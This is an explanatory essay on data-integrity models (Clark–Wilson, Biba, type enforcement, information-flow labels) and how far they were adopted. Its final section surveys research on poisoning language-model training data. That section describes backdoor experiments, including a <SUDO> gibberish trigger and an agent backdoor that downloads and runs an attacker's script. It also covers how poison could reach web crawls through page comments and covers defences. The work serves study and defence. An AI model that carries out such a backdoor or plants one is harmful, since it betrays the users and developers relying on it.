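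A well-formed transaction is a fixed procedure that changes data only in ways that keep it consistent. It is modeled on double-entry bookkeeping, which records each event in two places. When a customer pays a firm $100, the firm's cash goes up by $100 and the amount customers owe it goes down by $100. If someone changes only one of the two entries, the books stop balancing. In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change the accounts only by running approved procedures, each of which makes both entries.

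The model sorts the contents of a system into a few kinds:

- Constrained data items are the data whose integrity matters, such as account balances.
- Unconstrained data items are everything else, including whatever somebody types at a keyboard.
- Integrity verification procedures check that the constrained data is in a valid state. For a bank account, one check is that today's balance equals yesterday's balance plus deposits minus withdrawals. With $2,000 yesterday, $100 paid in and $300 taken out, the balance must be $1,800.
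- Transformation procedures carry out the well-formed transactions that change constrained data.

The Clark–Wilson model has nine rules. People have to verify that the procedures meet the five certification rules, C1 to C5, and the computer imposes the four enforcement rules, E1 to E4.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| C1 | Every verification procedure must correctly establish that all the constrained data is valid at the time it runs. |
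| C2 | Every transformation procedure must leave constrained data valid if it was valid before. The certifier lists the data that each procedure may handle. |
| C3 | The permissions in E2 must keep duties separate. |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for somebody to reconstruct what it did. |
| C5 | A transformation procedure that takes unconstrained data as input must, for every possible value, make either a valid change or no change. |
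| E1 | The system lets only transformation procedures change constrained data, and only the data listed for them under C2. |
| E2 | The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedure on which data, and blocks everything else. |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a transformation procedure. |
| E4 | Only somebody entitled to certify a procedure may change the lists attached to it, and that person may not run it. |

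E2 is the largest departure from the military models, whose basic permission is a pair of a user and a file the user may write to. E2 uses a triple of user, procedure and data. A bank teller, for example, may run the deposit procedure on the balances but may not write to them directly.

E4 stops a certifier from approving a crooked procedure and then using it. According to the University of Illinois slides, new software, like new data, enters the system as an unconstrained item. A program becomes a transformation procedure once somebody certifies it. Lipner had needed a privilege outside his rules for this step.

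### Why the data stays valid

Clark and Wilson argued for their rules by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. First, a verification procedure finds the constrained data valid, and C1 guarantees that this finding is correct. After that, only transformation procedures can change the data (E1), and each of them turns valid data into valid data (C2). The data therefore remains valid after any number of transformation procedures.

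The argument assumes that the procedures run one at a time, or have the same effect as if they did. If two procedures each read a balance of $2,000 and add a separate $100 deposit, both may write $2,100, and one deposit is lost even though each procedure is correct on its own.

The computer only has to keep lists and check them, which is a small task and the same for every business. C1 and C2 are harder because someone has to decide what "valid" means for a particular company and then establish that every procedure respects it, and the model gives no method for doing that. Mayfield and colleagues found in 1991 that the Clark–Wilson model was receiving more attention than any other, but noted that it was not "a formal mathematical model".

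The induction also proves only that the records agree with one another. They may still disagree with the world.

### Buying twenty chairs

Clark and Wilson used purchasing to show how separation of duty works. They split a purchase into placing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. The payment procedure works only if the records of the order, delivery and invoice exist and agree. Suppose a company buys 20 chairs at $100 each, and a different employee handles each step.

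| Step | Who does it | Honest purchase | Fictitious supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Purchasing clerk | Orders 20 chairs for $2,000 | Orders 20 chairs for $2,000 from a firm that doesn't exist |
| Delivery | Warehouse clerk | Counts 20 chairs and records them | Sees no chairs and records nothing |
| Invoice | Accounts clerk | Records a bill for $2,000 | Records a forged bill for $2,000 |
| Payment | Payments manager | The three records agree, and the money goes out | No delivery is on file, so the procedure refuses |

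In the fraudulent version, the purchasing clerk has invented the supplier and sent the bill from a friend's address. The accounts clerk is honest but cannot tell that the bill is false. The fraud still fails, because the warehouse clerk records only chairs that have arrived. To succeed, the purchasing clerk would have to recruit the warehouse clerk.

If one person could run all four procedures, that person could enter the order, confirm the delivery, record the bill and send $2,000 to an accomplice. Every procedure would have worked as certified, and the books would balance. The only error would be in the stock records, which would show 20 more chairs than the warehouse holds. A verification procedure that includes counting the stock would eventually find the gap, but the money would already be gone.

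Separation also catches honest errors. If the supplier sends 18 chairs and bills for 20, the delivery doesn't match the invoice, and someone has to investigate before the company pays.

The model provides this protection through the list in E2, which gives each employee one procedure, and through C3, which requires someone to check that the list divides the work. The protection depends on employees not conspiring. Clark and Wilson therefore suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that a would-be conspirator can't know in advance who will handle the other steps.

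### Letting untrusted data in

Most of the constrained data in a business begins as something a person typed or another company sent. Rule C5 requires the procedure that receives this input to turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, for every possible value, including values that no honest user would send.

For a transfer between bank accounts, the procedure receives an amount and two account numbers. A customer might enter "ten" instead of a number, name an account that doesn't exist, or ask for more than the balance. A dishonest customer might enter −500, hoping that subtracting a negative amount will add $500 to their own account. The procedure has to refuse all of these and leave both accounts unchanged. It must also never change one account without the other.

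The procedure must also use the same value it checked. Biba had addressed this problem in his discussion of the most protected part of Multics, which receives requests from ordinary programs. He recommended that it copy each request into its own protected memory and then check the copy, because otherwise a hostile program could submit a harmless value and replace it after the check.

Testing can't establish that a procedure meets C5, because nobody can try every input. For amounts and account numbers, a certifier can reason about all possible inputs at once, checking, for example, that the procedure rejects anything other than digits and any amount above the balance. This reasoning gets harder as inputs become less constrained, and no comparable checklist exists for ordinary prose, which some designers of AI agents now try to contain with rules like Biba's.

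C5 guarantees only that accepted data satisfies the constraints someone wrote down, not that the data is true. A limit on entry size would have stopped Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, but if the clerk had typed $820 instead of $280, a procedure that met C5 would have accepted it.

### The case against Biba

Clark and Wilson's main objection to Biba concerned this same crossing. A company has to raise data from low integrity to high every time it takes an order, which strict integrity forbids. In Biba's scheme, some trusted person or program has to examine the data and raise its level, but the rules don't specify how. The model therefore leaves out data entry, the source of most business data. Rule C5 makes the crossing part of the model. According to the University of Illinois slides, someone trusted vets the data under Biba, while under Clark and Wilson someone trusted vets the method once,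 and the method then handles every item. Designers of programming languages later built a similar step into their languages and called it endorsement.

The objection is valid for strict integrity, the policy Biba recommended, but less so for his report as a whole. His ring policy allows a trusted program to read untrusted data if the program validates it, and Biba wrote that someone would have to verify that it did. This is close to Clark and Wilson's rule C5. But Biba treated it as a weaker fallback for organisations that couldn't accept strict integrity, while Clark and Wilson made it the normal way of working.

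Biba's model also restricts calls. A program may invoke only programs at its own integrity level or below, so a customer's low-integrity program can't call the bank's high-integrity transfer service. Clark and Wilson's design, by contrast, relies on ordinary people asking certified procedures to act for them. The Multics hardware did permit calls from low to high integrity through fixed entry points known as gates, and Biba relied on gates to protect the core of the system.

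Sandhu made a more basic criticism in 1993, that Biba's lattice, the ordered set of integrity labels, is the secrecy lattice upside down. Secrecy rules let information flow only from low labels to high ones, and integrity rules let it flow only from high to low. But "high" and "low" are just names, so an administrator can give the most trusted data the lowest secrecy label and the least trusted data the highest. The secrecy rules alone will then keep untrusted data from flowing into trusted data. Anderson and colleagues point out that this can suit real systems quite well, since system software needs very high integrity but doesn't need to be secret. Sandhu concluded that one-way flow covers only a small part of integrity, and that the older secrecy model already covered that part.

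He also found that the labels put an audit log at the wrong level. Every program, including the least trusted, has to be able to add entries to the log. Since no program may write above its own level, the log must have the lowest integrity level in the system, although an auditor needs to be able to trust it more than almost anything else. Lipner's scheme has this flaw, since it puts the system and application logs at the lowest integrity level and in no category. Sandhu added that labels only permit a program to write to the log and can't require it to. In the Clark–Wilson model the log is constrained data, so only certified procedures can write to it, and under C4 a procedure must write to it to be certified.

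## How far were the integrity models adopted, and what stood in the way?

When Clark and Wilson published their rules, the American government was already grading computers for security. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, known as the Orange Book, ranked products from C1 up to A1. From B1 upwards, an operating system had to enforce the military's secrecy labels, so manufacturers who wanted military customers knew what to build. The book had no comparable requirement for integrity, and some researchers hoped the Clark–Wilson model would fill the gap.

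### The attempt at a standard

In October 1987, 38 researchers, system designers and security managers met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to test the model. One of their five working groups dealt with assurance, meaning how anyone can know that a system will behave as promised. According to the report NIST later published, its members called the enforcement rules, which the computer imposes, "a solved problem" because they could point to several systems, some already on sale, that could impose them.

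The certification rules troubled the group far more. Clark and Wilson had argued that data stays valid as long as every procedure turns valid data into valid data. The group suspected that this argument used "valid" in two senses, because in practice a certifier checks a procedure against the few items it handles, while the conclusion covers all the data together. Suppose a bank must keep its total lending below ten times its reserves. A loan procedure might check each customer's income and make both accounting entries correctly, but a thousand correct loans could still break the limit. A rule that the books must balance does hold after any number of sound transactions, but the group pointed out that users could then corrupt the accounts in any way that kept them balanced. The group challenged Clark and Wilson to carry out the proof for even a trivial system and have a theorem-proving program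 check it.

They also doubted the procedures that verify the data. A programmer would probably write the check from the same specification as the procedure it checked. Most errors in specifications are omissions, so the check would omit the same thing.

The organisers allowed only negative comments in the closing session, and a proposed conclusion that the model was "a coherent and useful foundation" was not adopted. This format favoured the sceptics, according to the workshop's own summary. A different working group had found no flaw that invalidated the model and strongly supported its ideas.

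Clark and Wilson accepted much of the criticism. They conceded that "framework" might be a better word than "model", and thought separation of duty was probably the least understood part of the model. A computer can check that two accounts approved a payment, for example, but not whether both accounts belong to the same person. They thought the most important next step was to automate the tasks that the model left to people.

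The assurance group advised against setting any standard until people had considerable experience with the rules. Stuart Katzke of the standards agency nevertheless laid out a plan for one, with prototypes, another workshop to reach agreement, a draft national standard and tests for products that claimed to meet it. Participants in that workshop, held in 1989, could not agree on a definition, and the plan went no further.

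The National Computer Security Center, the part of the NSA responsible for the Orange Book, then tried to proceed without an agreed definition. In a study for the Center in 1991, Mayfield and colleagues replaced the definition with three goals, in order of increasing difficulty:

1. Stop unauthorised people from making changes.
2. Keep the data consistent with itself and with the outside world.
3. Stop authorised people from making improper changes.

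They listed 16 principles that serve these goals, such as giving each user the least privilege the job requires. They also listed many mechanisms, a lot of which had been in use for years. The formal models were "still rather primitive" by comparison. All five models they examined addressed the first goal, but only Clark and Wilson's addressed all three. They thought officials could start writing criteria while the research continued.

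The National Computer Security Center's *Integrity-Oriented Control Objectives* (1991) proposed a revision to the Orange Book, which had asked for a policy on who could see information and pass it on. The revision extended this requirement to how an organisation creates, uses, maintains and disposes of information, and added an objective on fault tolerance. The paper was a "strawman" for debate, and it left for later the specific criteria evaluators would need to test products.

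No integrity edition of the Orange Book followed. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, dates the Orange Book's retirement to December 2000. By then the United States and its allies were moving to the Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaced their national standards. Its catalogue of requirements includes some for integrity, such as detecting errors in stored data and undoing a faulty operation. The vendor or buyer chooses which requirements a product will be tested on, so a certified product need not follow Biba, Clark-Wilson or any other integrity model.

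### What operating systems kept

Most people have encountered Biba's idea through Windows, usually without knowing it. Since Windows Vista, every file and running program has had an integrity level. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four: low, medium, high and system. Ordinary users' programs run at medium. Windows checks the level before it checks the file's list of permitted users, so a low-level program can't write to a medium-level file even if the list allows it.

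Internet Explorer on Vista ran at the low integrity level. An attacker who took it over with a malicious web page could read most of the user's files but not change them. Chrome now runs the processes that display web pages at an even lower level, which Microsoft's *SYSTEM_MANDATORY_LABEL_ACE* calls "untrusted".

Windows blocks writing up but allows reading down, which makes it close to Biba's ring policy, which gives no protection against indirect sabotage. A medium-level word processor may open a low-level document, and if the document exploits a bug in the word processor, the attacker now has a program running at medium level. According to Ross Anderson, Microsoft dropped the ban on reading down, and also didn't use the levels to protect the system from its own users, which would have meant even more requests for confirmation. Windows also stops a program from reading a higher-level one,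 as Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains. Biba would have allowed that, since reading up threatens secrecy, not integrity. Microsoft still drew directly on the research, and its *Windows Integrity Mechanism Resources* includes Biba's report, Clark and Wilson's paper and LOMAC.

LOMAC, Timothy Fraser's Linux extension from about 2000, used the low-water mark with only two levels. System files were high, the network was low, and a program that read from the network dropped to low. Someone who broke in through a network service and gained an administrator's powers therefore still couldn't rewrite the password file. But some routine tasks, such as writing system logs, no longer fitted the rules and needed specially trusted code, as an earlier edition of *Multilevel Security* notes. The Linux version died out. The FreeBSD operating system includes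 a version of LOMAC and a separate module that enforces both bans of Biba's strict integrity. An administrator has to switch them on, so probably few systems use them. The Biba module also has a special label that exempts chosen programs from its rules.

Type enforcement, the approach that spread furthest, has no integrity levels. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed it in 1985 as an alternative to Biba. Each program runs in a domain, each file has a type, and a table lists what each domain may do to each type. Suppose a company wants every order checked before it reaches the ledger. The table lets the receiving program write only "raw orders", lets the checking program read raw orders and write "checked orders", and lets the ledger program read only checked orders. No other program may write checked orders, so an order can't reach the ledger without passing through the checker. Under strict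 integrity, the checker would need an exemption because it reads low-integrity data and writes high-integrity data, whereas type enforcement gives it only those two permissions.

In 1991 Mayfield and colleagues knew of only one integrity design that anyone was building into a real system, which was type enforcement in Honeywell's LOCK computer. The NSA later used type enforcement in SELinux, a Linux extension it released in 2000. Android has applied SELinux's rules to every process since version 5, released in 2014.

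| System | Writing up | Reading down | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows integrity levels | blocked | allowed | on by default |
| LOMAC | blocked | allowed, but the reader's level drops | optional FreeBSD module |
| FreeBSD Biba module | blocked | blocked | optional |
| SELinux type enforcement | no levels; a table decides | no levels; a table decides | on by default in Android and some versions of Linux |

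Type enforcement keeps Clark and Wilson's link between a program and the data it may change, but leaves out certification. The table is also hard to write, because its author has to consider every way the types might interact. Ross Anderson explains that one shortcut is to run the system for a while, record what it does and block everything else, but this gives little assurance that the resulting policy is right.

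### Databases and accounts

Clark and Wilson's rules resemble the way business databases work, and the influence ran mostly from databases to the model. Database designers had already developed the transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, in the 1970s. In a modern database, an administrator can bar a teller from editing the table of balances and let the teller only run a stored procedure that makes transfers. The database makes simultaneous transactions behave as if they had run one at a time, a property that Clark and Wilson's proof depends on. It can also reject any change that breaks a declared constraint, such as one that would take a balance below zero, so it does a small part of the checking that Clark and Wilson left to human certifiers.

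Their triple of user, procedure and data is harder to reproduce. At the 1989 workshop, Tom Chen's group suggested building it from two pairs, one linking users to programs and the other linking programs to data. Mayfield and colleagues gave a counterexample, which can be simplified as follows. Suppose Ann may use the payment program only on the payroll account, and Ben may use it only on the suppliers' account. The pairs must let both of them run the program and let the program change both accounts, so Ann can also pay money out of the suppliers' account. Mayfield and colleagues concluded that existing systems couldn't implement triples, four years after the assurance group had called enforcement solved. Stored procedures have the same problem unless the procedure itself checks who is running it.

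Separation of duty has fared better. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires managers of listed companies to report on their controls over financial reporting. Auditors now look for employees with conflicting permissions, such as someone who can both add a supplier to the company's records and pay it, and software companies sell tools to find these conflicts. No other Clark–Wilson rule has been used as thoroughly, but companies adopted this one for legal reasons. It also doesn't always work, as Citigroup's $81 trillion error showed.

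### Tracking information inside a program

Biba's low-water mark lowers the level of a whole program, so reading one untrusted email affects everything the program does afterwards. Dorothy Denning, who took part in the 1987 workshop, had published a more precise approach in 1976 that can label each variable inside a program. The labels form a lattice, so any two have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a program computes z = x + y, the label of z must be at least as restrictive as L(x) ⊔ L(y), the join of the labels of x and y.

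Combining a trusted number with an untrusted one gives an untrusted result, just as combining a public number with a secret one gives a secret result. An accounts program can then hold an untrusted email in one variable and a trusted balance in another, and only values that depend on the email are labeled untrusted.

Information can also flow without being copied. Suppose a program sets *pay* to 1 if an email contains the word "yes" and to 0 otherwise. The sender decides the value of *pay*, even though none of the email's text is copied into it. Denning's rules cover this by joining the label of the condition to the label of everything the program sets as a result. A compiler can check these rules before the program runs.

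Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied a precise goal for such checks in 1982, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands, and let w′ be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. Noninterference requires that, for every w,

what the second group sees after w = what the second group sees after w′.

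Noninterference requires that one group's commands have no effect on what another group sees. For secrecy, the first group handles secrets and the second has no clearance. Mayfield and colleagues pointed out that the same idea can serve integrity, with untrusted users as the first group and people who rely on the data as the second. For example, a ledger would have to read the same if someone deleted every command from untrusted users.

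This is stronger than Biba's theorem about chains of copies, because it rules out any influence on what the second group sees. It is also far too strong for a shop, where deleting the customers' orders ought to change the sales ledger.

Secrecy has the same difficulty. A login program has to reveal whether a guess matched the secret password. Programming language designers call this deliberate release declassification. Its counterpart for integrity is endorsement, in which a program marks an untrusted value as trusted. Jif, a research version of Java from Andrew Myers's group at Cornell University, requires programmers to write both steps explicitly, so reviewers can find them.

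The programming language Perl has had a cruder form of endorsement since about 1990. In its "taint mode", Perl marks data from outside the program and refuses to use it in commands that could change files. The programmer clears the mark by extracting the data with a pattern that describes acceptable input. But Perl doesn't check the pattern, so one that accepts anything also clears the mark. Perl can require the programmer to include a check, but Clark and Wilson's rule C5 would also require someone to establish that the check is good.

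Attackers may also try to steer these steps. For example, if a program releases the average salary of a group of employees, an outsider who can change the list of names can reduce it to one person and learn that person's salary. Steve Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification in 2001 to ensure that an attacker learns no more by interfering than by watching. It requires that if the attacker can't tell two possible secrets apart under one way of tampering with the input, they can't tell them apart under any other.

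In 2017 Ethan Cecchetti, Myers and Owen Arden added a matching condition for endorsement. Suppose Alice bids $500 in a sealed-bid auction. An information-flow system may let Bob's program calculate with her bid even though he can't read it, provided that the result stays hidden from him. His program sets his bid to hers plus $1. If the auction endorses this as a genuine bid, Bob wins without learning the amount. Their rule, transparent endorsement, lets a program endorse a value only if the person who supplied it was entitled to read it, so Bob's bid fails. They called the two conditions together nonmalleable information flow, after ciphers that prevent an attacker from changing an encrypted PAY 100 to PAY 900 without reading it, and proved that any program accepted by their language's rules satisfies both.

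Languages of this kind have stayed mostly in research. They also don't guarantee that an endorsed value is right. If Alice meant to type $500 but typed $5,000, her bid would pass.

### Why so little spread

The most common complaint about integrity models is that labels sink to the lowest level. This explains well why the low-water mark model was not widely adopted. Biba predicted the problem, and LOMAC ran into a version of it. Secrecy labels have the opposite problem. Ross Anderson describes systems in which everything drifts up into the most secret compartment, or breaks up into thousands of compartments that can't communicate. But sinking labels can't fully explain the limited adoption of integrity models, because they don't occur under strict integrity, and a file's label in Windows or SELinux doesn't sink when a program reads something untrusted.

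Deciding which labels to assign was another obstacle. Governments have long-established criteria for marking a document Secret, but nobody had criteria for marking a file "high integrity". Companies also tend to distinguish employees by job rather than by trustworthiness. Mayfield and colleagues thought that labelling data for Biba's model might cost much more than it was worth. Windows avoids this problem by using a handful of levels and assigning most of them automatically, which suggests that the objection applies more to fine gradations than to levels in general.

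Clark and Wilson's objection to strict integrity, that it shuts out untrusted input, applies outside business too. In Ross Anderson's example, a car's airbag is on a less critical network than its engine, but the car should cut the engine when the airbag goes off, in case of a fuel fire. Real systems therefore need trusted programs that are allowed to break the rules, and Biba's model has no way to confine them. This is a strong argument against strict integrity, but it doesn't explain why Clark and Wilson's model wasn't adopted whole, since their rule C5 exists to let untrusted input in.

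The effort of certification seems the best explanation for the Clark–Wilson model's limited adoption. Enforcement is a general service, so work done on it once benefits everybody. For example, a team in Australia took roughly 20 person-years to prove that the 8,700 lines of code in the seL4 operating-system kernel meet their specification, and a further proof in 2011 showed that the kernel limits what each program can change. Every application that runs on seL4 benefits from these proofs. Certifying a payroll procedure, by contrast, helps only one company, which has to repeat the work when the tax rules or the software change. The assurance group noted that even the division of duties may change, because a firm may require one signature on a cheque below $1,000 and two above it, and firms reorganise.

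The models can also bring less benefit than expected, because a bug in a trusted program can corrupt data without any forbidden flow. If Sandhu was right that most integrity problems come from authorised people trying to do their jobs, an organisation may reasonably prefer to spend its money on testing, backups and having a second person check the work.

Clark and Wilson argued that integrity needed mechanisms of its own, separate from those in the Orange Book, but some specialists would deny that there was a missing mechanism to adopt. The working group on the size of data items and procedures at the 1987 workshop wanted a single model for secrecy, integrity and continuity of service, because the same mechanisms could be useful for all three. The history of memory protection gives this view some support. Mayfield and colleagues recalled that engineers first built it to stop one faulty program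 from overwriting another, and only later recognised that it could also keep secrets. SELinux likewise uses the same table to control who can read a file and who can change it.

The case for shared mechanisms is therefore good for enforcement but much weaker for certification, because no mechanism designed to keep a ledger secret can check whether an entry in it is plausible.

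## Can a model be protected from corrupted training data?

Biba's rules and Clark and Wilson's rules both assume that someone can trace which data a result depends on. Training a machine-learning model makes this tracing almost impossible.

A large language model is trained to predict text. A program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual token more likely. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens, most of them from public web pages. Any passage can change any parameter, and the finished model contains no record of which passages changed which parameters.

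Under the low-water mark policy, a model and everything it writes take the integrity level of the least trusted page it learned from. Labels on individual values, like Denning's, give the same result, because each output depends on nearly all the parameters. The label is accurate but useless, since a poisoned model gets the same one as a clean model.

Under strict integrity, developers could train only on trusted text, which would leave them very little. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training data, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Clark and Wilson's rule C5 would admit untrusted text after a check, but no such check exists for ordinary prose. Mistakes are also harder to correct than in a bank's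 records, where one bad entry can be reversed, because a developer who finds a bad document may have to train the model again from the start.

### The 250-document experiment

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by inserting or altering examples in its training data. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens.

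Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

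According to Anthropic, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, `<SUDO>`, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger. They tested for this on 300 prompts by comparing the models' output with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict.

A rise of 50 in perplexity already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than 20 times smaller.

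One likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned examples. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out. When they further trained a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, they also found that about the same number of poisoned examples worked whether they mixed them with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

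The main experiment has limits. It taught models to produce gibberish, which is a nuisance and probably one of the easier things to teach a model. The largest model was small by current standards. The poisoned models also didn't go through the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

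### Harder behaviour needs more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes on a software change, stating that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a certain command. That command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

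The backdoor survived. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts that mentioned such a path. The figures for the smaller agents were 51.9% and 13.1%. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command. They also did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests, so a developer checking only their abilities would not have noticed the backdoor.

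But 0.1% of that text was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, using a rare string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So a harmful action can survive clean training, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant one.

The number of poisoned examples needed also varies with the behaviour being planted and the stage of training. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset). No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Clean examples helped to hide the backdoor but did not block it. Models trained on more poisoned than clean examples tended to misbehave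 even without the trigger, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

The share of poisoned text does seem to matter for damage without a trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction of the training text and found that the drop in the model's ability to predict clean text grew roughly as a power of that fraction. An attacker who wants to make a model generally worse therefore has to poison more text as the dataset grows, unlike one who wants a backdoor.

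An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them. Graf and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the odds of doing this through comments on other people's web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled carried comments. Of the injected comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that remove poor-quality text. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if the crawler visited them all. A program that posts automatically could make either number of attempts.

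Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments could make a model favour one company over its rival. The raw models clearly shifted, but later training on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because a model has read plenty about the two companies that could counteract a mild preference, but almost nothing that would counteract a rare trigger.

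### What a signature on scraped text proves

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, the industry group that maintains the SLSA build records, released the first full version of a tool for signing AI models. It signs a list of hashes, one for each file in the model. Signing guards against substitutions like one in 2023, when the French company Mithril Security altered an open model to give a false answer about the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real publisher's. Anyone who checked for the real publisher's signature would have caught the swap.

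As with SolarWinds, a signature doesn't help if the corruption happened before signing. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on ten poisoned examples. The model then reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. Anyone who makes such a model can validly sign it with their own key.

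In principle, an outsider could check a model the way they would check a reproducible build, by fixing every source of randomness and repeating the training. This is impractical for large models because the outsider would need all the data and about as much computing power as the developer used.

Signed datasets help most when the text could change between collection and use. Some datasets list web addresses instead of containing the text. If an owner lets an address lapse, an attacker can buy it and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Checking the download against a hash recorded when the dataset's publisher first read the page reveals the change, but it also flags harmless changes.

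Web text can also be bad before anyone collects it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in the copies that developers download. A signature on scraped text shows only that the collector had exactly this text when signing it, not who wrote the page or whether the writer was honest. If writers signed their own pages, each signature would link the text to a key, but an attacker could create keys as easily as web accounts.

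ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a 2025 information sheet from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries. The sheet treats training data as part of the AI supply chain, and still advises organisations to record where data came from, verify it with hashes and sign trusted revisions. This is good advice for a company fine-tuning a model on its own records, because it knows its suppliers and can refuse data from anyone else, but it is much harder to apply to a crawl of the whole web.

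Developers can still use provenance to decide which text to treat with suspicion. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find new comments. These steps would make an attack harder but can't show that the remaining text is clean.

### Splitting the data and voting

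Replicating a model can protect against poisoned data only if the copies learn from different data. Copies trained on the same text learn the same backdoor.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this into a guarantee. Their method has three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another.
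2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. For each question, the models vote, and the most popular answer wins.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and so affects at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer can't change as long as the number of examples added or removed is at most

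(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down.

If the method would settle a tie in the runner-up's favour, one has to subtract 1 from the gap first.

Suppose 25 models vote 18 to 7. The gap is 11, and half of that, rounded down, is 5. Five poisoned examples can change at most five votes, leaving the vote at 13 to 12, so the answer stands. Six could reverse the result to 12 to 13, but only if each landed in a different part of the data and switched its model's vote from the majority to the minority. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the same vote guarantees protection against only two altered examples.

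This guarantee avoids the problem that Knight and Leveson found in independently written programs, because it is based on the votes the models actually cast and doesn't require their mistakes to be independent. But it ensures only that a limited amount of poisoning can't change the answer, which will still be wrong if most of the models are wrong for some other reason. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

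The drawback is that each model trains on much less data. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the number was nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by using each example to train several models in a planned pattern.

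Better voting may not improve protection much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs n examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn efficiently.

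Text is harder to protect than a choice between labels, because each word of an answer depends on the words before it and there are enormously many possible answers. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models that call software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small model on each. For the median test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the group of models call a different tool. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

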